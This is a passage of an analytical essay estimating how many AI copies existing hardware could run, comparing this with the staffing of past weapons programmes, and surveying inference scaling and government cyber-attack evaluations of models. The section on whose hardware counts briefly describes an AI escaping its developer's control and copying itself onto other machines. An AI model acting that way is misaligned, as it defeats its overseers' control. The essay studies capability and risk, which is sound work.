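| 1,000 scientists for three years | 3,000 | 216 billion | 0.7 server-years | 7 server-years | 690 server-years |
| Los Alamos | up to 5,500 | 396 billion | 1.3 server-years | 13 server-years | 1,300 server-years |
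| South Africa, direct weapons staff | up to 7,200 | 518 billion | 1.6 server-years | 16 server-years | 1,600 server-years |
| Biopreparat, scientists and engineers | up to 162,000 | 11.7 trillion | 37 server-years | 370 server-years | 37,000 server-years |

The six-hour estimate for the Nth Country design assumes that 1,000 copies could split the work perfectly, which they could not. A single copy running continuously at 10 tokens a second would take 250 days. Either way, the job is small enough that hardware would not be the obstacle, even if it needed 1,000 times as many tokens.

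Only the Biopreparat estimate becomes large by the standards of the AI industry. With 1,000 times the tokens, doing all of the Biopreparat scientists' work in one year would take 37,000 servers, or about 300,000 H100s, roughly a sixth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Spread over the original 18 years, the work would take about 16,000 H100s. These totals also assume that the model can do the work and that many copies can share a project as well as a team of people can.

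### What the headcounts leave out

The Manhattan Project's 345,000 person-years of labour would convert to about 25 trillion tokens, or 79 server-years, but this figure means little because most of that labour went into building and running plants. An AI that did all of the project's thinking would have saved at most a few per cent of the labour, and it would have done little to reduce turnover, which was highest among construction workers.

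Later programmes also started with knowledge from earlier ones. The Soviet biological programme drew on the wartime Japanese and American programmes, including two books by a leading American participant, according to Leitenberg. Counting only its own scientists therefore leaves out some of the thinking behind its weapons. An AI trained on the published literature would start with much of the same knowledge.

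Knowing how a weapon works saves less labour when most of the work is physical. The Soviet builders knew that an atomic bomb was possible and had details of the American design from spies, but they still had to build the industry. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet project involved about 600,000 people, about as many as the Manhattan Project hired. The two totals may not count people in the same way, so the similarity is only suggestive.

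Weapons programmes also rely on engineering done by their suppliers. According to the Nautilus Institute paper, programmes buy commercial parts and materials because this is quicker and cheaper than developing their own. No programme's headcount includes the engineers who developed those products. A project that relied on AI could buy many of the same things, but its purchases might attract attention.

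Secrecy increases the number of staff a programme needs, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Hundreds of thousands of applicants to the Manhattan Project needed background checks, and Wellerstein says that Hanford and Oak Ridge turned away a huge number of them. Soviet officials compartmentalised their biological programme so strictly that, according to Zilinskas, few people even in the army's General Staff knew about it. Teams that cannot talk to one another are likely to repeat each other's work. Secrecy also deprived South Africa's programme of much of the outside help it had expected, so its staff had to solve some problems themselves. A group using its own AI copies could avoid some of this extra work, since it would have fewer people to vet and fewer who could reveal the secret.

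Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, is not in the table because *AI and Cheap Weapons* gives no headcount for the group's weapons staff. The cult's record suggests that staff numbers were not the main problem. It grew the microbes it had obtained but did not realise that its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. A larger team with the same misunderstanding would only have grown more of it, so one adviser who recognised the mistake could have made more difference than a hundred extra workers.

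## How many copies can a given amount of hardware run, and how fast?

The server in the Los Alamos calculation ran 1,000 copies at once, an ordinary number for a large model. A machine that can hold one copy can usually run dozens or hundreds, because the copies can share nearly all the memory that the first one needs.

### The smallest machine

Kimi K2.6, a model with public weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token, a design known as *mixture of experts*. The chips still have to hold all trillion, since the next token may need different ones. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Kimi K2.6 therefore needs at least seven H100s, like the model in the earlier arithmetic, and in practice a standard server of eight, which has 640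 gigabytes of memory.

After loading the weights, which all the copies share, that server has 140 gigabytes left. Each copy also needs its own memory for a record of the text it has read and written so far. On Epoch AI's figures, this record takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens of text, so the server has room for about 500 copies. The first copy takes 500 gigabytes, including the weights, and each later one adds about 280 megabytes. With 128,000 tokens each, the server would have room for only about 31 copies.

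Larger models need larger machines, but chips are also gaining memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 800 gigabytes in the same format and would need ten H100s. SemiAnalysis, which runs public tests of AI hardware, lists each chip in Nvidia's GB200 system as having 192 gigabytes of memory and each chip in the newer GB300 as having 288. Five GB200 chips or three GB300 chips could hold the model.

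### Why many copies cost little more than one

To write one token, a chip has to move the model's weights from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI calculated that a GB200 rack, a cabinet of 72 linked chips that can read 576 terabytes a second, takes 0.87 milliseconds to read Kimi K2.6's weights once. Through *batching*, the rack can use that one reading to write the next token for every copy it is running. Running only one copy would leave most of the arithmetic circuits idle while the weights were being read.

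The table applies Epoch AI's idealized formula to requests in which each copy reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000.

| Copies on the rack | Tokens a second for each copy | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,140 | 11,400 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 1,740 | 380 | 667,000 |

Going from 10 copies to 100 slows each one by only 5%. At about 870 copies, the arithmetic circuits are fully busy. Beyond that, adding copies doesn't change their combined speed, so doubling the number of copies halves the speed of each.

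Real racks are slower. Epoch AI adjusted its formula to fit 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. In the best fit, the arithmetic circuits reached 65% of their rated speed and the memory 30%, and each step had a fixed delay of five milliseconds. The adjusted estimate for a whole rack is about 400,000 tokens a second, down from more than 600,000. It includes the gain from *speculative decoding*, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. The estimate is still an extrapolation, since the largest test runs used far fewer chips than a full rack.

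Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users find acceptable. If each copy writes at that speed, 400,000 tokens a second is enough for about 11,000 copies, or 160 per chip.

### Faster copies or more of them

Operators choose how to balance the number of copies against the speed of each. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test of this tradeoff. The testers replay recorded sessions of coding agents working on real software, with up to 200 turns and an average of about 27,000 input tokens per turn. They add agents until the hardware can no longer keep each one at a required speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the required speeds are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, and a system can serve more agents at the slowest speed than at the fastest.

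NVIDIA claims that at 180 tokens a second, its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 chips. Part of that gap may come from tuning, because NVIDIA submitted its own settings for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis staff set up the H200 and warned that the H200 results could be improved.

The amount of text each copy must keep in view matters as much as the speed. Epoch AI estimates how much text all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce with Kimi K2.6. These chips make up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

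| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output of all 3.4 million chips, tokens a second | Output of eight chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 47,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 14,000 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 1,200 |

The assumption that an eight-chip server produces 10,000 tokens a second is therefore reasonable if the chips are recent and the server runs coding agents, whose requests average about 25,000 tokens. For the longest texts, the assumed speed is about eight times too high. But Epoch AI's speed estimate for those texts may be too low for agents, because it treats each request as new. An agent that takes many turns mostly rereads the same text, and operators can store the results of processing that text and reuse them.

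### Running copies on the hardware that trained the model

Developers use far more hardware to train a model than to run one copy of it, so when training ends they can run a great many copies on the same machines. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, a 2023 essay by a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, derives a formula for the number of copies.

1. Running a model with *p* weights costs *kp* FLOP per token, where *k* is a constant of about 2.
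2. The developer trains it on *m* tokens per weight, which makes *mp* tokens altogether.
3. Training on a token costs about three times as much as running the model on it, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to see how each weight should change. Training therefore costs 3 × *kp* × *mp* = 3*kmp*² FLOP.
4. If training takes *N* seconds, the hardware performs 3*kmp*²/*N* FLOP per second.
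5. Each token costs *kp* FLOP to produce, so the same hardware can generate **3*mp*/*N* tokens per second**.

For a model with a trillion weights (*p* = 10^12), trained on 20 tokens per weight for three months (*N* = 7.9 million seconds), this gives (6 × 10^13) / (7.9 × 10^6), or about 7.6 million tokens a second. That is enough to run 760,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

The formula gives more copies for larger models because training compute grows faster with model size than the compute needed to run each copy. A model with ten times the weights takes ten times as much compute to run, but it also needs ten times the training text, so it takes a hundred times as much compute to train. If training still takes three months, the developer needs a hundred times the hardware, which can run ten times as many copies.

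The essay also considers a developer that trains a model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of 2023. Those chips could then produce about 23 million tokens a second, or about 500,000 streams at 50 tokens a second. A smaller training run would leave more of the world's chips free to run the model. The essay therefore treats 23 million tokens a second as a rough minimum for any model the world has enough chips to train, provided that people want to run it on that many chips.

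Several of the formula's assumptions no longer fit current models:

- *Training text.* The figure of 20 tokens per weight comes from research published in 2022. Meta trained Llama 3, which has 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per weight. This is easy to correct, since *mp* is simply the total number of training tokens. Fifteen trillion tokens over three months would give 5.7 million tokens a second.
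- *The cost of writing.* The formula treats generating a token as ordinary arithmetic. In practice memory speed often limits writing, and long texts make it worse. Speculative decoding and lower-precision arithmetic work in the other direction.
- *What training consists of.* Developers now also train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding good attempts, which takes a lot of computing without adding to the training text. A developer that does this owns more hardware than the formula implies.
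- *Speed.* The essay left open whether larger models would run slower than the 30 to 40 tokens a second of its day. A later comment on it reports that 100 became common for leading models, and that specialised chips reached about 1,000. The total number of tokens doesn't depend on this, but the number of copies does.

### The published estimates

Holden Karnofsky (2022) arrived at several hundred million copies by assuming that a human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP a second to run. His figure for running it is a tenth of the central estimate of the human brain's computing in the report he relied on. On these assumptions, the computing used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. Running them all at once would take about 16 million H100s, roughly the whole world's stock at the start of 2026. Karnofsky was describing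 what a single developer might own in about 2036.

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 essay, estimates how many copies of an AI could run on the hardware used to train it. An *overhang* here means that the hardware to run many copies already exists by the time somebody develops powerful AI. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 24,000 H100 chips, each of which can generate about 2,000 tokens a second with that model, for a total of about 48 million. The essay's estimate of 1.6 million copies requires 30 tokens a second for each, but its text gives the rate as 40, which would allow 1.2 million. A bigger uncertainty is whether an AI able to do any human job would have the same ratio of training hardware to the hardware needed to run each copy as a 70-billion-weight chatbot, as the essay assumes.

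Amodei also bases his estimate on training hardware, and expects that by about 2027 the machines that trained a model could run millions of copies of it. At the speed he assumes, a million copies would do the work of 10 to 100 million people.

Another estimate, written for a course run by the AI safety training organisation BlueDot Impact, uses several methods. One starts from a projection that a leading developer might have the equivalent of 102 million H100s in 2030. If its model is 100 times the size of GPT-4, each chip would produce about 2.6 tokens a second and the whole fleet about 261 million, enough for 26 million copies running at 10 tokens a second each. The estimate's brain-based method gives about 23 million copies for 2030, but this agreement is only weak evidence that the figures are right, because both methods depend on the same kind of forecast of how fast developers will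 buy chips.

Epoch AI made its own estimate in October 2025, of how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on tasks that AI could already do. It put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, combining reports of OpenAI's hardware with the number of ChatGPT messages. It then converted tokens into people in two ways:

- People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis OpenAI could run 80 million workers.
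- In software tests by METR, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour. On that basis OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million.

Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to about 300 million. The range is wide mostly because it is unclear how many tokens equal a day of human work. Dividing the same hardware's computing power by a brain's supposed 10^15 FLOP per second would give only about 100,000 workers.

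The If Anyone Builds It supplement guesses that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running in August 2025. The estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day suggests that this is about ten times too low. It works out to 220 million tokens a second, so each of 200,000 copies would have to write 1,100 a second. At 100 tokens a second, there would be about 2.2 million copies.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that the world's computing power can support 6.8 million "digital employees" in 2026. It assumes that 3.6 million Nvidia H200s are in use for inference and that each group of eight produces 1,500 tokens a second after allowing for idle time. Each "employee" writes 100 tokens a second, so a group supports 15. The post checks this against the AI industry's revenue, which gives about 8 million, and its electricity supply,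 which gives about 15 million. All three methods assume the same 100-token rate, so their agreement is little evidence that the rate is right.

At 100 tokens a second each, 6.8 million AI employees would write 680 million tokens a second, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's 2026 range of 500 million to 20 billion. The same total output would support 68 million employees at 10 tokens a second each. The table shows what each estimate counts.

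| Estimate | Hardware | What counts as one | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | One developer's training hardware, about 2036 | 10^14 FLOP a second | About 300 million for a year |
| *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* | Hardware that trained a trillion-weight model in three months | 10 tokens a second | 760,000 |
| *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* | 24,000 chips that trained Llama 3 | 30 tokens a second | 1.6 million |
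| BlueDot course project, chip method | One developer's 102 million H100s in 2030 | 10 tokens a second | 26 million |
| Amodei | One developer's training hardware, about 2027 | A copy at 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions |
| If Anyone Builds It | OpenAI's service, August 2025 | A running copy of GPT-5 | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's inference hardware | One person's working day | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
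| 01.me | The world's inference chips, early 2026 | 100 tokens a second | 6.8 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026, converted | 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips | 10 tokens a second | 50 million to 2 billion |

Each row measures something slightly different. The definition of one copy changes the estimate by a factor of ten or more, and the size of the model also changes it. The estimates assume, rather than show, that the copies could do everything a person can. They count how many could run if such a model existed and needed about as much computing power as assumed.

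### Whose hardware counts

The BlueDot project counts only the hardware that one developer would own. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that soon after the first human-level AI appears, most of the world's hardware would be running copies of it. He gave four ways this could happen:

- The AI escapes its developer's control and copies itself onto other machines.
- Somebody leaks or steals the weights.
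- Competitors build something equivalent, perhaps within months.
- The developer rents the hardware. An AI that can do any remote job earns more per chip than any other use, so its owner can outbid every other customer of the cloud companies. If two developers have such an AI, they bid against each other, and the chips run human-level AI whoever wins.

The project team answered that the hardware might stay with one developer for a substantial time. They said rival firms would be buying chips for themselves, and a government that built such an AI would probably keep it off machines it did not control. They expected few developers to be near the front, so counting the others would only double or triple the total. They also thought an AI that was barely at human level would be less likely to escape than a much smarter one. Another participant added that the developer could buy hardware only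 as fast as its customers decided to spend, and that cloud companies have existing contracts to honour.

Much of the case for a long period rests on reasons AI might stay at about human level for some years. Progress might plateau, governments might order a pause, or a war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of new chips. Byrnes replied that these are reasons nobody would build a better AI, and have little to do with where the existing one runs. A war that stopped chip production would leave existing chips working, and it would give rival states more reason to steal the weights. He seems right. A pause that bound every leading developer might keep competitors from catching up, but it would not stop a theft.

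The argument about contracts holds up better. Epoch AI found in 2026 that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while hardware capacity grows 3.4-fold, so a developer that suddenly wanted the world's chips would find most of them busy. It could still get them, but over months or longer, as contracts ended and revenue arrived. Byrnes accepted that there might be such a delay but doubted that much would happen during it to change what came afterwards.

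In early 2026, the number of copies that could run depended more on what counts as one copy than on whether the hardware was one developer's or the whole world's. The world had about nine times as much AI hardware as OpenAI, but the gap in copies would be smaller because many chips are unsuited to running a large model. Epoch AI's range for the number of copies OpenAI alone could run spans a factor of 750.

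### If each copy has to think longer

Most of these estimates assume that a copy writing at about the pace of human thought does about as much work as a person. In the Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the first human-level AIs may reach that level only by using far more inference compute on each task. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, the 760,000 copies of the trillion-weight model do the work of only 7,600. This holds whether one copy reasons for 100 times as long or 100 copies attempt the same task in parallel.

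The correction shouldn't apply in full to every estimate. Epoch AI's 2025 figure already includes some of it, because the METR tests counted the tokens GPT-5 used, about 3 to 33 times what a person would use at the speed of thought. Operators can also adjust the amount to the task. In Ord's example, a user might use 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem and no extra on an easy question.

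Ord infers that the first human-level AIs might for a time cost more than the people they could replace. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, while the engineer would cost $50 to $100. A hundredfold increase would raise the AI's cost to between $100 and $1,000. Its developer would then have little profit to spend on renting more chips, which weakens Byrnes's fourth route.

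The shortage might not last long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that inference becomes about three times as efficient each year, and Epoch AI puts growth in hardware capacity at 3.4-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that the number of copies of a given quality grows about tenfold a year. Growth at that rate would make up for a hundredfold reduction in about two years.

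## How far can a small model make up for its size by computing longer?

*Inference scaling* means using more compute when running a model on a task to get a better result. On some problems it lets a small model match one more than a hundred times its size, and on others it barely helps. Using a hundred times more compute per task is a serious cost for a company with millions of customers, but it hardly matters to someone who wants one answer and can wait. That person could run a model small enough for a single chip on one problem for a week.

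### Four methods

The simplest method is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can notice a mistake and change course. Developers now train *reasoning models* to do this at length. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) reports that on some mathematics and science tests, a similar model without this ability would need ten times the training compute to do as well. He wrote the post during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Extra copies cannot speed up this reasoning much, since each step depends on the one before.

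In *majority voting*, the model answers the same question many times and a program picks the most common answer. This needs no verifier, but it works only if the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A vote among 11 attempts is right 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right 98%. If the model picks the right one only 40% of the time, votes of those sizes are right 25% and 2% of the time, so more computing makes the result worse.

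With a verifier, the model can keep trying until one answer passes. Tests can check computer code, for instance, and a proof checker can confirm every line of a formal proof. If the verifier gives a score instead of a pass or fail, the program running the model keeps the highest-scoring answer, a method called *best of n*.

Step-by-step search uses the verifier before the answer is complete. In *beam search*, the model writes several versions of the first step, the verifier scores them, and the program discards the worst. The model then writes several next steps for each remaining version, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The verifier is usually a *process reward model*, a second AI model trained to judge unfinished reasoning.

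*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the percentage solved by three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models. The last column uses whichever verifier method worked best for each model.

| Weights | One attempt | Majority vote | Best method with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 |
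| 7 billion | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| 72 billion | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

With a verifier, the smallest model did about as well as a model 14 times its size in one attempt. The largest model gained much less, partly because it had less room to improve. Small models did best with step-by-step search, while the largest did better with best of n, which picks among complete answers. Liu and colleagues explain that large models make fewer mistakes along the way, so they need checking at each step less.

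### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

With a perfect verifier and independent attempts, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance and 500 give it 99%.

Checking each step can save far more. Suppose a task takes ten steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and one wrong step ruins the result.

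1. In one pass, the chance of getting all ten steps right is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.
2. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the model may try it up to five times, the chance of getting one step right is 1 − 0.5^5, or 96.9%.
3. The chance of getting all ten right is then 0.969^10, or 73%.

The model writes at most 50 steps this way, and fewer than 20 on average. To reach 73% by writing complete answers and checking only the results, it would need about 1,330 attempts, or 13,300 steps.

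These gains disappear when *p* is effectively zero. If a model succeeds once in a billion attempts, 500 attempts have a one in two million chance of producing a success. Often *p* is zero because the model lacks a fact or never learned a technique, so all its attempts fail for the same reason. Step-by-step search has the same weakness, since a single step the model cannot take stops the whole search.

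A set of test problems normally contains a mixture of easy, hard and impossible ones. If the values of *p* are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, every tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly the same number of solved problems, so the score rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computing. Each equal gain therefore takes ten times as much computing as the last. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derive this logarithmic pattern from a mathematical model of reasoning as a search through a network of skills.

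### When the verifier makes mistakes

A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, the chance that an accepted answer is right is:

***p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)**

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but not that the accepted answer is right.

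| Chance of success per attempt | Verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers | Verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% of accepted answers are right | 91% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% |

If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and a verifier catches 99% of its mistakes, ten of every eleven answers the verifier accepts are still wrong. A strong model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt, with no verifier, will always beat a weak model that succeeds 1% of the time and relies on that verifier.

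Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this problem in programming tasks. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each task in one set and 50 in another, used the ordinary tests as the verifier, and then ran much more thorough hidden tests on the solutions that passed. Weaker models wrote more solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Some of the weaker models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model of the time, even with unlimited computing.

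Stroebl and colleagues also included a penalty for each wrong answer. Even if computing is free, the best number of attempts was then often below ten, because the problems that take many attempts are the ones where false positives are most likely. When the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the reward for a right one, as it would for someone whose failed attempt would alert the police, the best number of attempts for a weak model can be zero.

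A better verifier raises the limit. Proof checkers never accept an incorrect proof, and it matters less if they reject some correct ones, because the model can write more. AI models are less reliable verifiers. Liu and colleagues found that some gave worse results than a simple vote when they judged answers from a model unlike the one whose answers they were trained on. One gave short answers high scores even when they were wrong.

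### How much training does extra inference replace?

Games provided the first clear evidence that a program can trade one kind of compute for the other. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, could choose a move directly or search through thousands of possible continuations first. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reports that the program's rating was 3,055 without search, about the level of a professional, and 5,185 with it. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s, and a player 2,000 points ahead should win almost every game. Search works unusually well in Go because the rules limit the moves and settle who has won.

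Ord's Forethought essay cites a 2021 study by Jones that measured this trade-off in board games. For language models, the main early source is Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). It covers several techniques, including written reasoning and *pruning*, which removes less useful weights so that a model needs less compute to run. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can reduce compute roughly tenfold. Villalobos and Atkinson also warned that results varied too much between techniques and subjects to give a precise general figure.

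In 2024, Snell and colleagues showed that the best way to use inference compute depends on how hard the problem is, so a program should choose a method for each question. Liu and colleagues reported that earlier work of this kind had shown small models beating models up to 23 times their size.

Ord turned the early measurements into a formula in the Forethought essay, with an order of magnitude written as OOM:

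**effective OOMs = OOMs of pre-training + 0.7 × OOMs of inference**

*Pre-training* is the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Under the formula, using 100 times as much inference has the same effect as multiplying pre-training compute by 25 (1.4 orders of magnitude), and using 10,000 times as much is equivalent to multiplying it by about 630 (2.8 orders). Ord's example rounds the 630 up to 1,000, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the inference performs like one trained with 10^27.

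The figure of 0.7 is a rough midpoint. In a later technical report for the policy institute GovAI, Ord estimates that ten times as much inference is worth 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, and adds that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. At those rates, four orders of magnitude more inference would be worth 100 times as much pre-training at the lower end and 10,000 times as much at the upper end.

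Ruiloba Portilla got a similar rate from newer data by plotting models' scores against the tokens they used and their training compute. He concludes that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders more inference compute, so one order of inference replaces 0.71 orders of training. In his main example, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, and models trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many tokens, or only about 1.2 orders of magnitude, and the increase in compute was probably smaller still, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and use less compute per token. On this example, inference may therefore be a better substitute for training than he concludes.

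The comparison has other weaknesses. Each point averages the ten best models in a group, and those models come from different companies and years. Developers improved their methods while also increasing training compute, so the data cannot fully separate the two effects.

Ruiloba Portilla adds a limit on how far Ord's formula applies. In every half-year of releases he examined, scores stopped rising after some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. The maximum useful number of tokens has generally grown over time, but scores still level off. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* likewise limits the trade between training and inference compute to a span that is often a few orders of magnitude.

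Ord accepts that plateaus exist and that getting past them takes substantial research. But he points out that developers are doing that research quickly, since OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, a small reasoning model. The plateau therefore depends on current methods, and nobody knows how much further it will move. However, someone running an old small model alone is limited by the methods available today.

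Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, agrees that scaling inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks that a model can solve at all, meaning those where *p* is above zero. The reply also argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, so a task that needs an expensive search this year may need only a cheap one soon.

### Small models with search against much larger ones

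Liu and colleagues gave a 3-billion-weight Llama model a verifier and compared it with a single attempt by a 405-billion-weight Llama model. In most of their experiments, the small models wrote between 4 and 256 candidate answers per problem. Their tests included AIME24, the 2024 problems from a hard American mathematics contest for high-school students.

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
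| Llama, 1 billion weights | Search, 512 candidates | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama, 3 billion | Search | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama, 405 billion | One attempt | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Search with a 72-billion-weight verifier | 91.0% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | One attempt | 92.4% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | Search | 95.2% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | One attempt | 97.3% | 79.8% |

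The 3-billion-weight model beat the large one on both tests, but its lead on AIME24 was only nine problems to seven, out of 30. The 1-billion-weight model beat the large one on MATH-500 but fell well behind it on AIME24, probably because the harder problems contain more steps that so small a model cannot take at all. The comparison also favours the small models because the large one ran without search, which would presumably have improved its results too.

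Liu and colleagues calculate that the 3-billion-weight model used less compute than the large one even while running, 3.07 × 10^17 FLOP against 4.25 × 10^17. At two operations per weight for each token, the smaller figure is enough to generate about 50 million tokens, or 100,000 per problem if it covers all of MATH-500. Generating 256 solutions of 400 tokens each would take about that many, so the figure seems to leave out the verifier's compute.

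A verifier that reads every token once adds compute in proportion to its size. Liu and colleagues tested verifiers with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Adding the smallest would bring the small model's total to about 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP, slightly more than the large model uses, and adding the largest would bring it to about 18 times what the large model uses. The small model's saving in training compute is much less doubtful, because the large model took 225 times as much compute to train.

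Even with the largest verifier, one H100 running at its full rated speed would need about eight seconds per problem. The extra computing for a single question is trivial on any powerful hardware.

The result also fits Ord's formula fairly well. If we count only the small model's text, generating 256 candidates takes 256 times the inference, which the formula converts to a factor of 49 in pre-training. Including the largest verifier's inference raises that factor to about 460. The true difference in training compute is a factor of 225, which lies between the two.

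The two small DeepSeek rows show how much a small model can gain from a larger one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained the 7-billion-weight model on 800,000 samples of reasoning written by the full DeepSeek-R1, a process called *distillation*. On AIME24, the distilled model scored 63.3% in one attempt, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 36.7% with search. Distillation therefore helped more than search here, and the two together beat the full DeepSeek-R1's single attempt. A distilled model takes little computing to run, but some of its ability comes from the large model's expensive training.

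*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) similarly reports that a 3-billion-weight Qwen model with beam search did about as well as a 32-billion-weight one on three sets of mathematics problems. The size gap is smaller than in Liu and colleagues' comparison, but this is a cleaner test of size because both models come from the same family.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports tests of eight open models of 7 to 235 billion weights on four sets of reasoning problems, which generated more than 30 billion tokens. No single method of using extra compute worked best in every case. For a given type of model, performance kept rising with the compute budget if the user chose the right method for each budget, but always using the same method gave worse results.

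Developers who expect users to make many attempts can also train a small model on far more text than the usual rule of about 20 tokens per weight recommends. This takes more training compute for the model's size, but each later attempt takes less compute than a larger model's would, so the same compute budget allows more attempts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that small models trained this way are consistently the best choice. Ruiloba Portilla's data show developers already moving in that direction, with models shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size the rule recommends.

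A model may need a minimum size, however long it computes. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues that found a size below which a model cannot learn rare and complex tasks, even from unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity. Searching longer would not give the model an ability it had no room to learn. If dangerous knowledge is mostly rare and complex, this limit matters more than the average rate at which computing time can replace size.

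### How scores on cyber tasks change with the token budget

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models on simulated hacking tasks. These models are much larger than the ones in the mathematics experiments, so the tests show how much a strong model gains from computing longer. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token limit doubled, and about 8% of tasks were solved only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million. An average attempt at the highest limit cost around $10.

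AISI also measured the longest tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports roughly 2 hours for the best models with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Using 20 times the tokens increased the task length about sevenfold.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them AISI researchers, found that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so larger budgets widened the gap between them. This counts against the idea that a weak model can catch up just by computing longer, although newer models aren't necessarily larger. The newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. The number of tokens they needed for a task fell less evenly.

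One AISI test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, stopped making progress within the 100-million-token limit, apparently because it could not take the next steps at any budget. A 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, got much further. When AISI first tested it, it was still improving at 100 million tokens, but it could not finish a second simulated attack, on a network that included industrial equipment. A later version became the first model to complete both attacks.

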